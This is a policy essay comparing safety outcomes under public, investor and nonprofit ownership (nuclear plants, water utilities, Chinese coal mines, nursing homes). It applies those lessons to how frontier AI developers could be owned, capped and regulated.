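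Congress split the agency in 1974. The NRC took over civilian safety the following January, while reactor development and weapons went to a new energy research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. Worries about conflicting duties were one motive for the split. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government also wanted one body to develop every source of energy.

After the split, the NRC regulated the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies electricity in the Southeast, but not the federal weapons plants. The department that produced the weapons largely remained responsible for safety at those plants.

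The weapons plants left serious damage. The government owned sites such as Hanford in Washington State and Rocky Flats in Colorado, and paid private contractors to run them. The contractors worked largely in secret and under pressure to meet military production targets. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989, and its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5m. According to *Living in Dose* (Cram, 2016), a report released by the White House in 2000 found "credible evidence" that weapons workers might face a higher risk of illness from radiation and chemicals. Congress set up a compensation programme for the workers that year.

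TVA's record was poor too. In 1975 a worker at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for about seven hours and disabled emergency cooling equipment. By August 1985 TVA had shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety and management problems. The NRC demanded an explanation, and TVA agreed not to restart the reactors without the NRC's approval. The first reactor restarted in 1988. Browns Ferry 1 did not restart until 2007, and Davis and Wolfram left it out of their comparison, which makes the unsold reactors look more reliable than they were.

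In 2011 the NRC gave TVA's Browns Ferry plant a red finding, the most serious of its four grades, over a failed valve in a cooling system. In 2020 it proposed fines of about $900,000 for violations at TVA's Watts Bar plant, which included giving the regulator inaccurate information. Public ownership did not make TVA careful. But the NRC could keep TVA's reactors closed, while no outside regulator had that power over the weapons plants for most of the Cold War.

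### Chernobyl, South Korea and Fukushima

The Soviet state designed, owned, ran and regulated the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to the design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods, which should have stopped the reactor, could briefly increase its power. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody fixed it in time. The experts also criticised the regulator's lack of independence.

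No shareholder stood to gain from ignoring that warning. The officials and engineers responsible had production plans to meet and reputations to protect, and worked in a system where it was hard to challenge a superior. In July 1986 the government moved management of its nuclear plants from the energy ministry to a new, specialist ministry of atomic energy, but the state still owned them.

In 2012 and 2013, it emerged that suppliers had faked quality documents for thousands of parts for South Korean reactors owned by Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a subsidiary of the state-controlled electricity company. Some suppliers had also faked test results for control cables that needed to work during an accident. In May 2013 the nuclear regulator ordered two reactors to shut down and kept two more from starting. The government had made the regulator independent of the ministry promoting nuclear power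 less than two years earlier. By October the authorities had indicted 100 people, including senior figures in the state electricity industry.

The investor-owned Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a similar scandal a decade earlier. It admitted in 2002 that staff had falsified inspection records, and by the following April all 17 of its reactors were out of service for checks. Shutdowns are expensive, which gives owners a reason to maintain their plants but also gives managers a reason to hide defects, evidently in state companies too.

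TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, far higher than the plant could withstand, but the company put off building new defences. An inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

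The Fukushima accident supports the premise that damage can exceed what a company can pay. Japanese law set no ceiling on TEPCO's liability, but the government estimated in 2016 that the accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion in total, several times the company's stock market value before the accident. The state lent TEPCO money to compensate victims and took majority control in 2012.

Investor ownership alone does not explain the Fukushima accident. The Onagawa plant, owned by another investor-owned company, Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but survived the same tsunami, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. A handful of famous failures cannot show which kind of owner has more accidents, because they are not a random sample and leave out the plants where nothing went wrong. They do show that public ownership does not guarantee caution, and that both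 kinds of owner can do badly when the regulator is too close to them.

Some wider evidence suggests that scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that US reactors reviewed for longer before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. The result holds after many statistical controls, although the longer reviews may not have caused all of the difference. Scrutiny is also expensive. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, argues that federal safety standards have led to costly overdesign.

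Even an independent regulator can give way to plant owners. In 2002 workers at the privately owned Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that NRC staff had let the owner postpone an inspection largely to spare the company the expense. *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* (Sullivan, 2011) reported on renewed criticism of the NRC after Fukushima. *Scientists demand enforcement of nuclear power fire safety regulations* (ISHN) reported that scientists accused the NRC of allowing 46 reactors to operate in breach of its fire rules. These included reactors at the publicly owned Browns Ferry plant, but most had private owners.

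### What carries over to AI

The NRC licenses every reactor, keeps inspectors at each plant, and can order a reactor to shut down. Owners need its permission to run a reactor at a higher power than the licence allows. No regulator yet has comparable routine power over frontier developers. Italy's order against ChatGPT concerned only personal data. The European Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market under the EU's AI Act, but it does not license each training run or keep inspectors inside the companies.

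AI developers have less financial reason to look for faults than nuclear owners, who lose money when a fault closes a plant, because a developer loses money by holding back a model to check it. Some faults do drive a developer's customers away, such as a chatbot that keeps failing or a breach that exposes their data. But a model can sell very well while giving a few users dangerous help, and the developer may lose no income until that help leads to a disaster.

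A regulator could change that calculation. In the earlier release example, investors are $4bn better off if the company releases the model without further tests. Suppose that inspectors had a 25% chance of discovering the skipped tests and would then suspend sales, costing the company $20bn. Releasing early would add an expected loss of $5bn, so the investors would wait. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, the added expected loss would be $2bn and the investors would still release.

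The example depends on the regulator knowing what to look for. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns, fires and radiation doses, and they know from decades of experience which faults tend to precede accidents. There are no agreed equivalent measures for AI. A developer that tests more thoroughly may report more dangerous behaviour than a careless rival, so a regulator that punished every bad result would discourage testing. It would do better to penalise developers for skipping tests or concealing the results.

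Hausman's warning about plants near closure applies to AI companies that are running out of money. A developer that will fail unless its next model succeeds has much less to lose from a suspension than one that expects decades of profits, so it may gamble. A government could remove that pressure by taking the company over and paying its bills, but this would also give the company's managers less reason to fear a suspension.

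If one ministry owned a developer, wanted it to beat foreign rivals, and decided whether its models were safe to release, that ministry would have much the same conflict of duties as the Atomic Energy Commission had. Splitting those jobs would not guarantee safety, as TVA's record shows, but it would at least let someone outside the ministry stop a release.

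## What happens when a government regulates its own utilities and mines

Giving a public owner an outside regulator helps only if the regulator is as strict with public bodies as it is with private ones. Nuclear power can't settle whether regulators are, because too few organisations own reactors. Water utilities, power plants and hospitals provide better evidence, because the United States has thousands of them, some public and some private, under the same federal rules. China's coal mines also allow a comparison, because they had several kinds of owner and thousands of miners died in them every year.

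### Why a regulator may be weaker against a public body

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2016) make the usual assumption that an organisation obeys a rule when doing so hurts it less than breaking the rule would. They argue that public bodies find it harder to obey rules than private organisations do, and suffer less for breaking them.

Suppose two water utilities, one owned by a city and one by investors, need the same new filter. The investor-owned utility can ask its state's price regulator to let it recover the cost from customers, through a fairly predictable legal process. The manager of the city's utility has to persuade elected officials, who may not want to annoy voters, to raise water bills or taxes.

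If neither utility buys the filter, the regulator has less power over the city than over a company. The residents the rule is meant to protect would pay any fine. The regulator can't credibly threaten to close the utility, because the city would have no water. Similarly, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, could not realistically close the US Navy. A company that breaks the law may also lose customers or see its share price fall, which is much less of a worry for a city department.

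Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lost several disputes and court cases over environmental objections to its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption from Congress. Private companies lobby too, but Konisky and Teodoro expect public bodies to succeed more often. A regulator that expects to lose an appeal has less reason to impose a penalty. Its officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants who are short of money.

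Let c be the price of the filter, k the political damage from finding the money (valued in dollars), p the chance of a penalty that survives appeal, F the size of the penalty, and r any other losses from breaking the rule, such as lost customers. A utility buys the filter if c + k is less than pF + r. Suppose the filter costs $10m and the penalty is $15m. An investor-owned utility with no political damage, a 60% chance of a penalty and $2m of other losses would expect to lose $11m by breaking the rule, so it buys the filter. A city utility with $1m of political damage, a 50% chance of a penalty and no other losses would lose $11m by complying but expect to lose only $7.5m by breaking the rule, so it doesn't buy the filter.

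Some of this has little to do with ownership. A regulator would also struggle to close a private company that supplied a city's only water, and a government that relied on a private developer's AI models to defend its networks might hesitate to suspend them. Public ownership also doesn't always prevent closure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the TVA's reactors shut for years.

### The soft budget constraint

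A public body with a soft budget constraint may also fear penalties less, because it expects someone else to pay them. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to explain why socialist firms could keep making losses.

A soft budget can make an organisation safer by letting it buy things that never pay for themselves. A mine can improve its ventilation even when coal prices are low, and a frontier developer could test a model for another three months without running out of money. But a soft budget also weakens the penalty for failure. In the earlier release example, investors would gain $4bn by skipping further tests, but they wait because a 25% chance of a $20bn suspension gives them an expected loss of $5bn. Suppose the managers of a state-owned developer care only about its accounts and expect the treasury to cover half the cost of a suspension. Their expected loss falls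 to $2.5bn, which is less than the $4bn gain, so they release the model.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the government wants from the organisation. Ministers can fund it without asking whether the spending earns a return, so they can pay for safety if they care about it, or for reckless expansion if they care mostly about output.

### Violations at American plants, hospitals and water utilities

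Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. They chose these industries because public and private facilities do much the same work. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

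They then compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, adjusting for past violations and for local income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up. They also adjusted for the size of each facility and, for water utilities, the source of the water. Public facilities did worse on all four measures:

| Measure, per year | Absolute difference for public facilities | Relative difference |
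|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital out of compliance | About 1 percentage point more likely | 9% more likely |
| Plant or hospital a high-priority violator | About 1 percentage point more likely | 20% more likely |
| Health violations per water utility | 0.02 more | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations per water utility | 0.18 more | 29% more |

High-priority violators are facilities that fail to meet core requirements, usually limits on pollution. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or if it does not treat the water as required. It commits a monitoring violation if it fails to test the water or report the results properly.

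The absolute differences are small. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so the gap is roughly 110 versus 120 facilities in every thousand. A public water utility would commit one extra health violation every fifty years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years.

The evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies is weaker. Public plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about 20% less likely to be fined, a gap of five percentage points. But they were only about 1% less likely to be punished at all, and public water utilities were about three percentage points less likely to face formal action. The last two differences were not statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that significance matters less here because their data cover almost every facility, but chance can still affect which facilities break the rules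 in a given year.

A 20% gap in enforcement could still change a decision. If the chance of a suspension in the release example fell by a fifth, from 25% to 20%, the expected loss would fall to $4bn, equal to the gain from releasing early. Managers who cared only about the accounts would then have no reason to wait.

The study does not prove that public ownership caused the violations. The gap was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro looked at every kind of facility that reports to the EPA under the Clean Air Act. They also had no measure of the age of each plant's equipment. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

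Other studies of drinking water found more mixed results. *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) examined every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. Systems had fewer violations where customers or regulators could compare them with others nearby. An earlier working paper, *Public or Private Drinking Water?* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005), reported small differences. Public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed contaminant limits and private systems were somewhat more likely to break monitoring rules, but this pattern was reversed among systems serving more than 100,000 people.

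Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, criticised this work for not adjusting fully for local conditions. Using more than two million violation records, they also found more health violations at public systems and more monitoring violations at private ones. Konisky and Teodoro may have reached a different result on monitoring because they left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people.

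Fu and colleagues noticed that many private systems that missed a required sample never sent it in later. Some may have done this deliberately, because a utility that does not test its water cannot discover a contaminant that would be expensive to remove. If so, their water may be worse than their health records suggest. A frontier developer could likewise choose not to test whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

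### Water systems that changed owners

Most of the utilities in these comparisons never changed owner, so differences in water quality may reflect other differences between towns with private water and towns with public water. In *Privatization and Quality*, Sorensen Montoya (2024) avoided some of this problem by following 49 municipal systems in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania that private companies bought between 2001 and 2022. Like Hausman's study of reactor sales, hers is a difference-in-differences comparison, and it gives most weight to the unsold systems that resembled the ones sold.

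After a sale, a system committed about 1.4 fewer violations a year than it otherwise would have. Most of the drop, about 1.1, was in monitoring and reporting violations. Health violations fell by only 0.12, and that drop disappeared in some versions of the analysis. But in tests of the water itself, average contamination, measured against the legal limits, fell by 20%, and contamination with substances that pose an immediate danger fell by 30%.

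A sale changed more than the owner, because the buyers were often much larger than the municipal systems and could call on more specialists. State price regulators also let private utilities earn a return on their investment, which rewards them for replacing old equipment. This may raise customers' bills. In Pennsylvania in 2020, 4,000 gallons a month cost an average of about $63 from a private system and $36 from a municipal one, although few of the systems in that comparison had changed hands.

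Public takeovers have improved water too. Towns took over nearly 40% of England's privately built waterworks in the late nineteenth century. *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?* reports that these takeovers cut deaths from typhoid, which spreads through dirty water, by nearly 20%. Deaths from causes unrelated to water did not change.

No regulator in Victorian England set legal limits on contaminants as the EPA does now. One explanation for the two results is that public ownership helps when nobody regulates quality, but private ownership can do well under regulation. Another is that the new owner in each case was more willing to invest. If the first explanation is right, public ownership of frontier developers would be most useful while AI regulation is weak. China's coal mines are a reason to doubt this, although at first they seem to support it.

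### State mines and village mines in China

*Regulating Death at Coalmines* (Wang, 2006) compares China's state mines with the small mines run by townships, villages and individuals. By Wang's figures, the small mines had almost ten times as many deaths per million tons of coal as the state mines in the 1980s and 1990s. Between 4,000 and 5,000 people died in the small mines each year in the 1990s, about three-quarters of all coal-mining deaths. The real number may have been higher, because owners often covered up deaths with the help of local officials.

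Tenfold looks too high for the state sector as a whole. The small mines produced about half of China's coal in the mid-1990s. If they accounted for three-quarters of the deaths, their death rate per ton was about three times that of all state mines. Wang may have meant the "key" state mines, the large ones that the central government controlled until 1998.

Deaths per ton can also exaggerate the danger to each miner. If a small mine where people dig by hand needs five times as many workers per ton as a mechanised one, a tenfold gap in deaths per ton would be only a twofold gap in deaths per worker.

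The mines differed in much more than ownership. Most of the individually owned ones had fewer than ten workers, so ventilation and gas monitors cost a lot per tonne of coal. Their managers and miners were mostly farmers with little training. Of the 8,512 small-mine managers who took qualification exams in 2002 and 2003, only 49% passed. Many mines had no licence, and owners who expected the government to close their mines had good reason to make money quickly and spend little on safety. Until 1999, the coal industry's own inspection system covered only state mines.

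Many of the small mines were not private, including some owned by townships and villages. Local governments relied on the small mines, private or not, for jobs and taxes. Wang describes safety officials who took bribes from mine owners or secretly sat on their boards. This is stronger evidence for barring inspectors from profiting from what they inspect than for state ownership of mines.

Safety varied a lot within the state sector too. Local state mines consistently had higher death rates than key state mines. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* compares two state mines in the city of Huaibei. One prioritized safety in managing its staff, while the other concentrated on controlling costs. The first had no accidents between 2004 and 2009, and its workers committed fewer than a quarter as many rule violations as those at the other mine, even though it had four times as many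 workers.

### Production targets and profit targets

State ownership did not prevent the worst years in China's state mines. About 700 people a year died in these mines in the early and mid-1950s, but 5,098 died in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960. This was during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Coal output doubled in 1959 and grew another 37% in 1960.

Wang thinks the deaths probably had to do with the hundreds or thousands of new mines that local governments opened in a hurry. The government had also abolished its mine inspection system, which it saw as an obstacle to production. The pressure to produce came from the state, not from shareholders or a need to make a profit.

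After the government restored inspection in 1962 and 1963, the death rate fell, reaching 4.43 per million tons of coal in 1965, the lowest of Mao's era. Inspection stopped again soon after the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and the rate rose. Wang concludes that inspection worked in this period even though the inspectors belonged to the ministry that produced the coal. Political upheaval may also have raised the death rate in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a public owner still needs inspectors.

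Soft budgets seem to have helped in the 1980s. Between 1981 and 1985, the state spent 1.15bn yuan on safety equipment for its mines. Annual deaths fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990 at key state mines, and from 1,970 to 1,016 at local state mines.

The government ended this funding after 1988. Mines were then supposed to pay for safety from a charge on each ton of coal, but from 1993 the government loosened its control over prices and managers, including how managers spent this money. Many state mines were losing money, and their managers wanted to cut costs. Between 1996 and 2000 the mines should have spent 840m yuan a year on ventilation and related precautions, but they spent 400m or less. Some managers had short contracts that rewarded immediate profit, so they had little reason to pay for improvements that would mostly benefit their successors. The mines still belonged to the state,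 but their death rates largely stopped falling in the 1990s.

A stronger profit motive did not have this effect at the American reactors that utilities sold, most likely because a reactor's owner stood to lose far more money from unsafe operation than a Chinese mine did. The US regulator could close a reactor, whereas Chinese inspectors in the 1990s could not order a mine to stop work, and some fines were as low as five yuan, less than a dollar. A state-owned frontier developer that had to cover its own costs would face the same temptation as those mines unless a regulator could make unsafe releases expensive.

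### Why deaths fell at every kind of mine

Chinese coal mining has become much safer since then. The industry's death rate fell from 4.64 per million tons in 2002 to 3.08 in 2004 and about 0.11 in 2017. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* shows improvement at both state mines and other mines. The rate at state mines had typically been around two since 1980, and it dropped below one after 2006. The rate at other mines had been above 12 in some years but had fallen to 4.32 by 2010.

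The industry became safer partly because the government closed tens of thousands of small mines, though many of them reopened. The mines that stayed open must also have become safer, because even if state mines with a death rate of two had produced all of China's coal, the industry would have been almost twenty times as deadly as it was in 2017.

At about the same time, in 2000, China set up a coal safety agency that had no responsibility for production. The agency's head office appointed the inspectors and its budget paid for the regional offices, so that local governments would have less influence over them. The Soviet nuclear industry had no such separation between owner and regulator before Chernobyl. China introduced it while the state still owned the largest mines.

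It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from regulation. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) also points to economic development, changes in the labour market and the financial health of the coal industry. Even without a change of owner, a profitable mine can afford better equipment, and miners with other job offers can refuse the most dangerous work.

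China also penalised public officials without fining the public. The central government gave each province ceilings for different kinds of accidental death, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives too. They also found a sharp break in the reported numbers at the ceilings, which suggests that some officials manipulated the figures. For coal, at least, Wright thinks the official statistics almost certainly reflect real progress.

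A government that owned a frontier developer could tie its officials' careers to safety in a similar way. It would need outside inspectors to check their reports, because a skipped test is much easier to hide than a death in a mine.

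## Nonprofit ownership and capped returns

China's state mines underspent on safety once their managers had to worry about profit. A nonprofit should be less prone to underspend, because the people who control it are not allowed to keep the profit. The best places to test this are nursing homes and hospitals, where nonprofits operate alongside investor-owned firms, quality is hard to see, and mistakes can kill.

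### The ban on distributing a surplus

Henry Hansmann, the theorist of ownership, also gave the standard explanation of why nonprofits exist. A nonprofit can pay its staff ordinary salaries, but it has to save whatever is left or spend it on its work. Hansmann argued in 1980 that this restriction reassures customers who can't judge what they are buying. For example, a woman who pays for her father's place in a nursing home may never find out if the home cuts its night staff, but she has less to fear from a manager who can't pocket the savings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) calls this the "contract failure" theory and credits it with five decades of influence.

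In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modeled the idea. A founder sells a product at price P and only then chooses its quality, q, which no court can verify. Quality costs c(q) to produce, and each improvement costs more than the last. Falling short on quality also harms the founder in non-monetary ways, such as a guilty conscience or a worse reputation, and b is the size of that harm per unit of missing quality.

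A for-profit founder keeps P − c(q) in cash and raises quality until c′(q) = b. A nonprofit founder can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as shorter hours or a nicer office, and values each dollar of them at d, which is less than one. This founder raises quality until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d, so the nonprofit's quality is higher because b/d is larger than b. The ban on taking the surplus in cash reduces what the founder gains by cutting corners, but it doesn't reduce the guilt or the damage to reputation.

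In the earlier release example, skipping further tests makes a developer's owners $4bn better off, so a chief executive with 0.1% of the shares would gain $4m. Suppose this person would pay $3m to avoid taking the risk. They would release the model at an investor-owned company, but would wait at a nonprofit where releasing it brought perks worth only $2m. A chief executive with no such scruples would release it in both cases, so the ban helps only if the people in charge already have some other reason to be careful.

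Glaeser and Shleifer show in their model that even entirely selfish founders may choose nonprofit status, because customers who trust it will pay a higher price. They expect for-profit firms to dominate where customers care little about hidden quality. Few AI customers will pay extra to protect strangers, so a frontier developer is more likely to become a nonprofit because its founders are altruistic or because it wants to attract altruistic donors and staff.

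### Ambition, capital and the temptation to convert

The model assumes that managers would rather have cash than anything a nonprofit can buy them. This may be wrong for people who build AI, since a researcher might prefer a billion dollars' worth of computing power for the next AI system to a billion dollars in the bank. For that person, d is close to one or above it, and the ban does little or makes matters worse. Managers can also want growth, prestige and high salaries, none of which the ban rules out.

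It is also unclear who would stop them. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, points out that nonprofit managers face no powerful shareholders and no threat of takeover. Their boards rarely answer to anyone outside, so nonprofits tend to drift towards serving their own staff. The main check on this drift is competition in outside markets, which in AI is also one of the reasons to worry about safety.

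*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and rejects comparing what their managers would gain by cheating. A nonprofit manager who would gain half as much as a for-profit one will still cheat if that gain outweighs the risk of getting caught.

A for-profit firm can also earn trust through its record. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeat customers and found that founders prefer for-profit status when reputations can last. Reputation probably protects against faults that an AI company's customers notice, but not against rare disasters.

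Raising capital is a more practical difficulty. A nonprofit can't sell shares in itself, and donations are unlikely to pay for a frontier developer's computers. Glaeser and Shleifer cite figures showing that private contributions covered 53.5% of American nonprofits' operating spending in 1964 but only 23.6% in 1993. A nonprofit that needs tens of billions of dollars has to borrow, sell shares in a subsidiary, or make a deal with a richer company, and it must then please whoever supplies the money.

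In the model, unrestricted gifts improve quality, because a manager who already has plenty of perquisites has less reason to seek more revenue. Money from investors who expect a return doesn't have this effect.

The ban on distributing profits costs a founder more as the surplus grows. If perks are worth half as much as cash, the ban costs the founder $5m when the surplus is $10m and $5bn when it is $10bn. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore think a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They also note that the ban reassures nobody if the founder can collect the money and then convert to a for-profit company. Many American hospitals have converted, although the law restricts what happens to the profits.

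### Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes

In 2009, Comondore and colleagues published a systematic review of 82 studies comparing quality in nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports the review's findings. In 40 studies, every statistically significant measure of quality favoured nonprofit homes, while in three, every such measure favoured for-profit homes. The other 39 did not consistently favour either type.

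The review also pooled results on four measures. A ratio of one would mean no difference:

| Measure | Nonprofit compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number or quality of staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers (sores from lying or sitting too long) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Deficiencies found by inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

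Nonprofit nursing homes did better on all four measures, but chance could explain the gaps in restraints and deficiencies. The reviewers estimated that Americans would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all nursing homes.

Residents were not randomly assigned to homes, so the homes may have had different kinds of residents. Homes that check more carefully for sores will also find more of them. An editorial accompanying the review implied that the evidence was too weak to guide policy.

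Ronald and colleagues disagree, partly because of two later studies covering almost 14,000 American homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether they live closer to a nonprofit home or a for-profit one has little to do with how ill they are, so both studies used distance in place of random assignment. Both found more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes, and one also found worse pain, mobility and everyday functioning.

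The evidence from homes that changed owner is less conclusive. Quality fell on some measures after homes in the United States and Sweden became for-profit. But homes that stopped being for-profit generally improved both before and after the change, so something besides ownership must have contributed.

If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is staffing, which is a nursing home's largest cost and the easiest to cut. Among 952 for-profit homes in California, the most profitable group had more serious deficiencies than the three less profitable groups.

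*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) followed 205,079 Australians for up to a year after they entered a care home. It matched residents on age, illnesses, medicines and earlier hospital visits. In cities, the risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit homes. In the regional areas nearest to cities, it was 17% higher, and in more remote areas there was no difference. The study did not adjust for staffing, which may be one way ownership affects mortality.

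Residents of government homes did not have a lower risk of death than residents of for-profit homes. In the nearer regional areas, they had a 20% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes but were 32% less likely to have an unplanned hospital stay. Fewer hospital stays could mean that care was better or that staff were slower to send sick residents to hospital.

Other countries' results are less favourable to nonprofits:

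- In Ontario, *Factors associated with pressure ulcer and dehydration in long-term care settings* reports more of both conditions in nonprofit and municipal homes than in for-profit ones.
- In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes.
- In Germany, *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* compared 10,168 homes on six kinds of quality at five price levels. For-profit homes scored lower in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but profit status and price together explained only about 3% of the variation. The significant differences were mainly among cheaper homes.

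Nonprofit nursing homes are probably a little safer on average, but many are worse than a good for-profit home. The surrounding market also matters. Ronald and colleagues observe that some nonprofits in mostly for-profit areas pursue revenue at the expense of quality, while for-profit homes tend to do better where most homes are public or nonprofit. A single nonprofit AI developer among investor-owned rivals would be in a similar position to a nonprofit home in a mostly for-profit area.

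### Deaths after private equity purchases

Private equity firms give managers an unusually strong profit motive. They buy companies largely with borrowed money, usually hold them for three to seven years, and pay their fund managers mainly through a 20% share of the gain. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Its data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. They also cover 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

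About one in six of these patients died during their stay or in the 90 days after it. Compared with other for-profit homes, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase, or about 2% of the average. But the purchased homes also started to admit healthier patients, which would partly hide any harm. When Gupta and colleagues used distance to correct for this, the increase was about two percentage points, or 11% of the average. They estimated a total of about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. That total depends heavily on the distance method, since the uncorrected estimate would imply less than a fifth as many deaths.

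Several other changes are consistent with worse care. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, feeding and moving of patients, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Interest payments more than tripled. But the homes employed more registered nurses, and the proportional rise in deaths was smaller among the sickest patients, who need those nurses most.

The study leaves out nonprofit homes, so it can show that a stronger profit motive is more dangerous than an ordinary one, but not that removing the motive would save lives. Private equity firms chose which homes to buy, and the study can't fully correct for that. Some patients seem to have come to no harm, and a few may have benefited. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio, also based on distance, found little sign that quality had fallen, but it did not look at deaths.

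The sale of American reactors also strengthened the profit motive, and routine safety didn't get visibly worse, but owners lose money when their reactors are unsafe. A nursing home may lose very little by providing poor care, because about three-quarters of its revenue comes from the government at daily rates that don't depend on quality, and patients largely ignore official ratings. Quality fell mainly at the homes that relied most on Medicare. A frontier developer whose model harms outsiders is more like the nursing home than the reactor owner.

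### Hospitals that saved the money

Evidence from hospitals suggests that a nonprofit may not spend new money on its mission. In a 2000 study, the economist Mark Duggan examined California hospitals that received extra government payments for treating poor patients. *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded in much the same way. Both drew poor patients with public insurance, who were profitable to treat, away from public hospitals and continued to avoid the uninsured. They put the new money into financial assets instead of better care for the poor.

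Public hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut their own subsidies by a dollar for every dollar received.

Savings can pay for care later, so a growing endowment doesn't prove that a hospital's managers are selfish. The study is also about poor people's access to care, not accidents. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban on taking profits makes managers altruistic. An AI nonprofit could likewise build up a large fund and spend little of it on making models safer.

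### What a cap does to a gamble

Gupta and colleagues compare a private equity manager's share of the profit to a call option, a contract whose holder gains if a price rises but doesn't bear the full loss if it falls. Limited liability puts shareholders in a similar but milder position. A capped return keeps the limit on their losses and also limits their gains.

Suppose a developer can follow a safe plan that is certain to leave it worth $50bn, or take a gamble with an even chance of leaving it worth $300bn or nothing. If the gamble fails, it also does $400bn of damage that nobody pays for. Society should choose the safe plan, because the gamble's expected return of $150bn is outweighed by $200bn of expected damage, for an expected loss of $50bn. Investors ignore the damage, so with no cap on their returns they compare $150bn with $50bn and choose the gamble.

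Now suppose investors receive everything up to a cap and a nonprofit receives the rest:

| Cap on investors' total return | Investors: safe plan | Investors: gamble (expected) | Nonprofit: safe plan | Nonprofit: gamble (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50bn | $150bn | $0 | $0 |
| $400bn | $50bn | $150bn | $0 | $0 |
| $200bn | $50bn | $100bn | $0 | $50bn |
| $60bn | $50bn | $30bn | $0 | $120bn |

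A $400bn cap changes nothing, because the company can't earn that much. A $200bn cap takes away some of the investors' winnings, but not enough to change their choice. A $60bn cap makes them prefer the safe plan. The cap has to be below $100bn in this example, so the possible gains must exceed it by a wide margin. A cap of 100 times the original investment, like OpenAI's first one, therefore restrains an investor only when even larger gains are a realistic prospect.

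Caps can also make investors more patient. In the release example, waiting for more tests reduces the company's value from $300bn to $290bn. If investors' returns were capped at $280bn, the delay would cost them nothing, and cutting the risk of an accident by two percentage points would be worth about $5.6bn to them.

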